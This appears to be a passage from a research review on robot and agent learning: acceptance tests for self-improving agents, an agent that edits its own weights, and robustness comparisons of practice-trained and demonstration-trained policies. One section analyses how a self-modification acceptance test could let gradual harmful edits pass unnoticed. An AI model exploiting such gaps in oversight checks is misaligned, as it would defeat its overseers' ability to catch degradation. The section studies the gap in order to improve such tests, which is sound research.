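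When the team accepted every change, success on the practice cases rose from 42% to 47% in five rounds, then fell to 38% by the tenth. Success declined more steeply with smaller batches of attempts, and in one run it dropped from 40% to zero within 20 rounds. The team also tried keeping a change only if the new version scored strictly higher than the current one on the same cases. The table shows the results of 30 rounds under this rule. The original version succeeded on 51% of the held-out tests, which used different tasks.

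| Attempts per round | Practice success, first and final version | Changes kept | Held-out success, final version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 20%, 40% | 1 | 47% |
| 10 | 30%, 70% | 3 | 54% |
| 20 | 40%, 55% | 2 | 51% |
| 100 | 41%, 60% | 8 | 67% |

An acceptance test therefore needs enough attempts to be useful. With ten attempts, the system mostly found changes that suited those ten cases. The team didn't use the held-out tasks to test the versions that accepted every change, so the evidence against unconditional acceptance comes only from practice cases. The team also ran each batch size only once.

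Even with 100 attempts per version, chance can decide which one scores higher. If two versions both succeed half the time and their results are independent, the new one will score strictly higher about 47% of the time. The rule Wei and colleagues used is somewhat stricter in practice, because the current version keeps its old score, and a lucky score is hard to beat. Still, among the 20 later versions they tested on held-out tasks, the accepted ones averaged 54.0% and the rejected ones 50.9%.

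Chance matters even more when the improvement procedure itself is being tested. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* compared an original procedure with a revised one, using three fresh runs of each. The revised procedure produced an improved agent in all three runs, the original in only one. If the two were equally good and four of the six runs succeeded, the revised procedure would still get three of those successes one time in five. The acceptance test also covered safety, and it rejected some candidates over one or two unsafe attempts.

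In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter test to changes in a model's weights. Their agent, the language model Qwen3.5-27B, did household tasks in a text-only simulation. Between working sessions, called days, it had a "night" to study its record, write code that edited its own weights, and compare the edited model with the unchanged one on the same tasks. It could keep an edit only after a final comparison on 256 tasks reserved for that purpose.

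On the second of four nights, the agent found that about a third of its steps produced no action because its reasoning ran into a limit of 512 tokens. It looked for a difference in its internal activity between concise and overlong replies, and expressed this as a direction *u*. Then it edited one of its 1,184 weight tensors:

W ← W + 10uuᵀW

This multiplies the part of that layer's output along *u* by eleven and leaves the rest alone. An earlier edit with the opposite sign had seemed to make the replies longer. In the final comparison, the edit reduced the share of steps without an action by 6.3 percentage points.

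On held-out tasks, the edit raised completion from 41.6% to 45.2%, a gain of 3.6 points (95% interval 1.9 to 5.2). The edited agent succeeded where the original failed in 15.5% of paired attempts, but the reverse happened in 11.9%. The other three nights ended with no change. On the fourth night, the agent withdrew an edit that had looked promising in small tests because it failed the final comparison. Fan and colleagues describe this as continual self-improvement, but only one improvement lasted, so there is no evidence here of improvements building on each other. A higher token limit or an instruction to be brief might also have fixed much of the fault.

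The test was better at confirming the intended repair than at detecting harm. An edit could pass if it clearly reduced the fault and did not clearly lower completion. Differences within two standard errors counted as noise. If edited and unedited agents disagree about as often as they did on the held-out tasks, two standard errors on 256 tasks come to about 6.5 percentage points. The test would then miss a 3-point drop in completion about 85% of the time. If every night's edit caused such a drop, completion could fall by 30 points over ten nights while each comparison with the night before looked acceptable.

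Also comparing each version with the original would expose such a decline, if the tests include old skills. FIND managed about 76 attempts an hour on a physical robot, so 256 attempts with each of two versions would take nearly seven hours. The team would also have to alternate between the versions, because wear on the gripper could otherwise make the one tested later look worse.

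## How much robustness has been measured

In most studies that tested agents under conditions they had never practised in, practice still raised success. It is less clear that practice makes policies more robust than demonstrations do. In the most direct comparison, policies trained through practice kept a much larger share of their success than policies trained on demonstrations when objects or the robot's starting position changed, but about the same share when the images changed. Most of this evidence comes from simulators, and very little concerns changes to the robot's body.

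### What a fair test needs

A robustness test has to use conditions that the robot didn't train under. The experiments in which DayDreamer's robot was pushed and the block-pushing arm was given a banana to push don't meet this requirement, because both robots kept training under the new conditions.

A robustness test also requires the robot's sensors to register the change. In *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (2026), four policies controlled a low-cost arm in normal light and then in about an eleventh of it. The cameras compensated so well that the images were barely darker. A team that reported only the light level would have mistaken the cameras' compensation for robustness in the policies.

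A fair comparison also requires the demonstration data to match the practice data in variety as well as amount. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, trained two policies to put a named object in a box, each on 400 demonstrations with a real arm. When all the demonstrations used one arrangement of the objects, the policy succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts with objects in new positions. When the demonstrations covered four arrangements, and training paired matching examples from different arrangements, it succeeded in 35 of 40. If a policy trained through practice had beaten the first policy by the same 80 percentage points, it might have done so because practice moved the objects into more varied positions.

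A report should give each policy's success rate under both the original and the new conditions, so that readers can separate robustness from general competence. Suppose changed lighting cuts an imitating policy's success rate from 60% to 30% and a practised policy's from 90% to 45%. The practised policy is better in both kinds of light, but each policy's success rate has fallen by half.

Small tests can reliably detect only large differences between policies. If two policies both succeed 70% of the time and each makes 20 attempts, then more than one time in five their scores will differ by at least 20 percentage points by chance. Reliably detecting a real difference between 70% and 80% takes about 300 attempts with each policy under each condition. At the pace of the FIND robot, that is about eight hours of testing per condition.

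Finally, researchers should repeat the test over several rounds, because a policy may become more specialised as it improves. Reinforcement learning in a simulator consists of hundreds of short rounds, so they can test the policy on unfamiliar conditions during training.

### Practice and demonstrations compared

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) come closest to meeting these requirements in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* They fine-tuned OpenVLA in a simulator to pick up an object and put it on a plate. One version imitated 16,000 demonstrations from a motion planner, a program that computes a path for the arm. Adding more demonstrations, up to 64,000 in total, brought no further improvement. The other version started with 140 demonstrations and then practised by reinforcement learning. It earned a reward of 0.1 for holding the right object and 1 for placing it correctly. Training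 covered 16 objects, 16 table surfaces and a range of positions.

The policy trained by practice overtook the one trained by imitation on unfamiliar objects and tables after about 400,000 steps, about a third more than the roughly 300,000 steps in the 16,000 demonstrations. The table shows the final success rates, averaged within each type of change.

| Type of change | Success, demonstrations | Success, practice | Share kept, demonstrations | Share kept, practice |
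| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 78% | 94% | | |
| Appearance (5 tests) | 64% | 77% | 82% | 82% |
| Objects and wording (7 tests) | 54% | 73% | 69% | 78% |
| Execution (3 tests) | 40% | 78% | 51% | 83% |

The appearance tests used new tables or laid textures over the camera image. The tests of objects and wording used unfamiliar objects and plates, rephrased instructions, and extra objects on the table. Rephrasing lowered the imitating policy's score by 11 points and the practised policy's by 5, while unfamiliar objects lowered them by 33 and 22 points, respectively. The execution tests put the object and plate outside the usual area, started the arm in an unusual pose, or moved the object during the attempt.

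Each result averages three training runs, and most of the differences are much larger than the variation between runs. But the study covers a single task in simulation, and all the demonstrations came from a planner, so none showed a recovery from a mistake. Human demonstrations or DAgger-style corrections might have narrowed the gap.

### Changes in appearance

Liu and colleagues suggest that neither kind of training taught the policies to cope with more visual variety than the training scenes contained. Later results mostly support this. In *π_RL* (2025), reinforcement learning in the same simulated task raised π0.5's success from 40% to 91% under the practised conditions, a relative gain of 127%. With unfamiliar textures and backgrounds, the relative gain was 74%, so the improvement carried over only partly. The paper suggests this was because the part of the network that processes images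 stayed frozen during practice. In a second simulator, practice in three scenes raised success in a fourth, with different textures, lighting and layout, from 61% to 79%.

Changed lighting can undo most of a real robot's gains from practice. In *RoHIL*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained an arm with HIL-SERL, which combines reinforcement learning on the robot with human corrections. HIL-SERL typically reaches near-perfect success on the workstation where it trains. The team then changed the lighting and ran 60 attempts per task with each method.

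| Method | Memory module | USB plug | Wiping a table | Circuit breaker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour cloning | 7% | 27% | 13% | 33% |
| HIL-SERL | 43% | 50% | 33% | 13% |
| RoHIL | 100% | 100% | 87% | 83% |

All the methods used data from the same original workstation. HIL-SERL did better than behaviour cloning on three of the four tasks, but this doesn't show that its success rate fell less, since behaviour cloning probably started from a lower one.

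RoHIL starts with the HIL-SERL policy and needs no further attempts by the robot. A video model redraws the recorded images under four other kinds of lighting, but the recorded actions and rewards stay the same. The policy then trains on a mixture of original and redrawn images, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. The large improvement came from showing the policy more varied images of attempts it had already made. *What to Ignore, What to React* (2026) also reports a gain from adding training objectives aimed at visual robustness. OpenVLA's success under unseen conditions was 78% with ordinary reinforcement learning and 87% with the added objectives.

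Practice in a learned simulator can make a policy slightly more robust. In *VLA-RFT* (2025), a policy trained this way improved under every type of disturbance tested. The largest gains, for changed goals and for several disturbances at once, were just over 6 percentage points.

### New tasks in familiar scenes

Many robot studies report results on LIBERO, the collection of simulated tasks that WoVR used. *APT* (2026) points out that LIBERO's standard test uses the same tasks, objects and style of instruction as its training data. Two newer benchmarks make the test differ from the training data. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) varies the camera, lighting, background, image noise, instruction wording, object layout and the robot's starting position, but keeps the task the same. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) also changes what the robot has to do. One test swaps the positions of the objects, and another asks for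 a different task in a familiar scene. *LIBERO-PRO* concludes that scores above 90% on the original benchmark mostly reflect memorised movements.

To study how such policies fail, Chen and colleagues watched 381 attempts by a π0.5 policy under changes of this kind. In 69% of attempts, the robot carried out a movement from its training or a mixture of such movements, and in only 4% did its motion become incoherent. When the team swapped two objects and also shifted them slightly, the arm adjusted accurately for the shift but went to the wrong object. The policy was using its camera to guide the movement but not to choose the target.

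They then tested whether practice would fix this. A version of π0.5 trained on demonstrations practised LIBERO's original tasks with reinforcement learning, and its success during training rose from about 80% to 88%. Averaged over four groups of tasks, success on new instructions was 18% both before and after practice. With swapped objects it was 34% both times. This was one fairly short training run, but the result makes sense because the policy can earn the reward in the original scenes by reaching for the usual place, without identifying the object.

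In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got a very different result with a system called PEAR. They started with Qwen3.8-27B, a general model that takes text and images, and gave it no robot demonstrations. At each turn, the model receives the camera images, reasons in words and outputs the gripper's next position. An attempt earns 1 if it succeeds and 0 otherwise.

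The training method compares a group of attempts that begin in the same state. If R is an attempt's reward, then:

advantage = (R − average reward in the group) / standard deviation in the group

If two of eight attempts succeed, each success gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The model becomes more likely to produce the reasoning and actions in the successes, and less likely to produce those in the failures. If all eight fail, the model learns nothing from the group because there is no difference in outcome to compare. Before training, the model succeeded on only 0.4% of LIBERO's long tasks, so about 97% of groups of eight attempts would have contained no success. The team therefore trained it on three sets of shorter tasks first. Its success rate on the long tasks rose to 39% before it had practised any of them.

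After training on all four groups, the model succeeded on 74.4% of LIBERO attempts, up from 1.6%. The table compares this model with a π0.5 policy that learned LIBERO from demonstrations.

| Test | π0.5, demonstrations | PEAR, practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original LIBERO | 96.9% | 74.4% |
| Objects swapped | 20.8% | 57.5% |
| New task in a familiar scene | 0.75% | 57.4% |

On LIBERO-Plus, where the tasks stay the same, the two lost similar amounts, 11 points for π0.5 and 12 for PEAR.

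The gap on new tasks is probably smaller than in the table. Tang and colleagues took the π0.5 figures from earlier papers. Chen and colleagues corrected how the benchmark delivers instructions and then measured 11% to 53% for π0.5 on new tasks, depending on the group, with an average of about 26%. PEAR is still more than 30 points ahead.

But the comparison can't show that practice caused the lead, because the two systems started from different models. PEAR's model could already read an unfamiliar instruction and reason about it, and it depends heavily on that ability. When the team set the trained model to reason more briefly, its success on the original LIBERO tasks dropped from 74% to 22%. A fairer baseline would be the same model trained on demonstrations, but Tang and colleagues didn't include one, partly because they expected such training to damage the model's general abilities.

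The before-and-after results are better evidence about practice itself. On RoboLab-120, a set of 120 simulated tasks not used in training, success rose from 5% to 22% after practice on LIBERO, then to 37% after further practice on two tasks from another simulator. Practice on some tasks clearly helped with others here, but it doesn't always. In *π_RL*, a VLA practised 45 simulated tasks and steadily improved at them, but its success on five held-out tasks fluctuated without a stable gain.

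### Learning from outcomes without a reward

Language agents allow a cleaner comparison with imitation. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues) started with expert demonstrations, as imitation does. In each situation from a demonstration, the agent also tried some actions of its own and recorded what happened next. It was not told whether an attempt had succeeded. One version of the method trained the agent to predict the outcomes, and the other trained it on written explanations of why the expert's action led to a better outcome than the agent's own.

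One of the tests was ALFWorld, in which an agent does household tasks through text commands. The table gives averages over three language models.

| Training | Familiar test cases | Unfamiliar test cases | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation | 78.9% | 67.2% | 11.7 points |
| Predicting outcomes | 84.1% | 75.2% | 8.9 points |
| Explaining outcomes | 84.4% | 73.7% | 10.7 points |

Both versions generally helped at least as much on unfamiliar cases as on familiar ones, with the same number of training steps as imitation. The smallest model was an exception and gained less on unfamiliar cases. One of the larger models gained 15 points on unfamiliar cases by predicting outcomes, but only 5 on familiar ones. The method also beat imitation on unfamiliar versions of a search task and a tool-use task, although success on the tool-use task stayed below 14%.

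This supports the argument that an agent benefits from seeing the results of its own choices, even if nobody scores them, but it is weaker evidence for robots. An agent that picks up a cup by typing a command can't misplace its grip, so these tests leave out most of the errors that compound in physical tasks. The agents also started from situations in expert demonstrations, so they mainly learned what happens one step away from a demonstration.

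### Recovery from errors and disturbances

The execution tests by Liu and colleagues are the strongest evidence that practice improves recovery. When the object moved during the attempt, the policy trained by practice succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 29% for the policy trained by imitation. The practised policy also learned to try again after a failed grasp, while the imitation policy tended to continue as if the grasp had succeeded. During practice, the arm covered a wider area and more gripper angles than in the planner's demonstrations.

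The advantage may depend on the model. *π_RL* repeated the test with two other VLAs and two forms of reinforcement learning. For π0, success under the practised conditions rose from 38% to about 78%, but success when the object moved rose only from 10% to 17% with one form and 11% with the other. For π0.5, success when the object moved rose from 14% to 36% with one form and 55% with the other. The paper suggests that π0 had come to rely too much on its joint-angle readings, which π0.5 does not use.

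Unlike these tests, which impose a disturbance from outside, *LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 40 simulated tasks in which the obvious approach fails for a hidden reason. For example, a card lies too flat for the gripper to pick up from above, so the robot has to slide it to the edge of the board first. The robot must notice that its attempt isn't working and find another way. *LEAF* records whether a robot succeeds cleanly, repairs its mistake during the attempt, or succeeds only on a second or third attempt.

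General models can do this to some extent without any training on the tasks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on the first attempt in 50% of 120 tests, and in most of those successes it had made an error and repaired it. On the tasks that reset after a failure, its first-attempt success rate was 45%. With three attempts, the rate rose to 62% when the model had no memory of earlier attempts and to 86% when it did. The difference of about 24 points comes from learning from its own failures, although the model retains none of this learning after the tests on that task end.

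Xie and colleagues also tested whether VLAs could learn from recorded failures. They trained two VLAs either on successful attempts alone or on successful and failed attempts, each labelled with its outcome. During testing, the policies always received the success label. The table shows how many tests each policy passed within three attempts.

| Policy | New scenes, successes only | New scenes, failures added | Training scenes, successes only | Training scenes, failures added |
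| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π0.5, shorter training | 5 of 31 | 3 of 31 | 14 of 62 | 5 of 62 |
| π0.5, longer training | 7 of 31 | 2 of 31 | 13 of 62 | 10 of 62 |
| DM0.5-MEM | 6 of 31 | 1 of 31 | 14 of 62 | 6 of 62 |

The counts are very small but fell in all six comparisons. First-attempt success on new scenes improved in only one case, from two tests to three. One possible reason is that the amount of training stayed fixed, so adding failures left less training on the successes. The labels may also have been too crude. RECAP labels each action by the progress that follows it, but here a good grasp at the start of a failed attempt got the same label as the mistake that caused the failure.

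LEAF's negative result provides little evidence about self-generated experience, because the VLAs learned from recordings of other agents' failures and did not practise. Those agents were mainly general models with much more capacity to reason, so the VLAs' own mistakes may have been quite different from the ones in the data. A direct test of the theory would let a VLA practise LEAF's tasks, then measure whether it recovers more often from errors on traps it has not seen before.

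### A different body

The best recent evidence on robustness to a changed body is PEAR's transfer to a real robot. Tang and colleagues trained the model on a simulated single arm and a simulated two-armed robot, then tested it on a real two-armed robot of a different make. The tasks were to pick up ten kinds of object and to line up blocks with a set square. The trained model succeeded in 18 of 30 attempts, and the untrained model succeeded in none. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 42% to 75%. A version trained only on LIBERO's single-arm tasks succeeded in 7 of 30, even though both tasks were also new to it.

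This is impressive transfer, but the design removes much of the difficulty of changing bodies. The model outputs where the gripper should go, and each robot's own software computes the joint movements. The instructions also describe the new robot and its cameras. If a weakened motor left the arm short of the target position, the model would have to detect and correct the error, which the 30 attempts did not test.

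Noise in a robot's movements is a little closer to wear. *RobustVLA* (2025) added random errors to the actions of several VLAs in simulation. The strongest of the standard policies succeeded 87% of the time with a little noise and 21% with three times as much. The paper found that reinforcement learning that rewarded only success did not prepare a policy well enough for noisy actions combined with rotated images. It added objectives that reward smoother, more stable behaviour.

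The four-legged robot that lost part of a leg found a new way to walk only after making more movements and revising its model of its body. None of the studies discussed here trained one policy by practice and a matching one by imitation, then changed the robot's gripper or motors and compared the two policies before any retraining.
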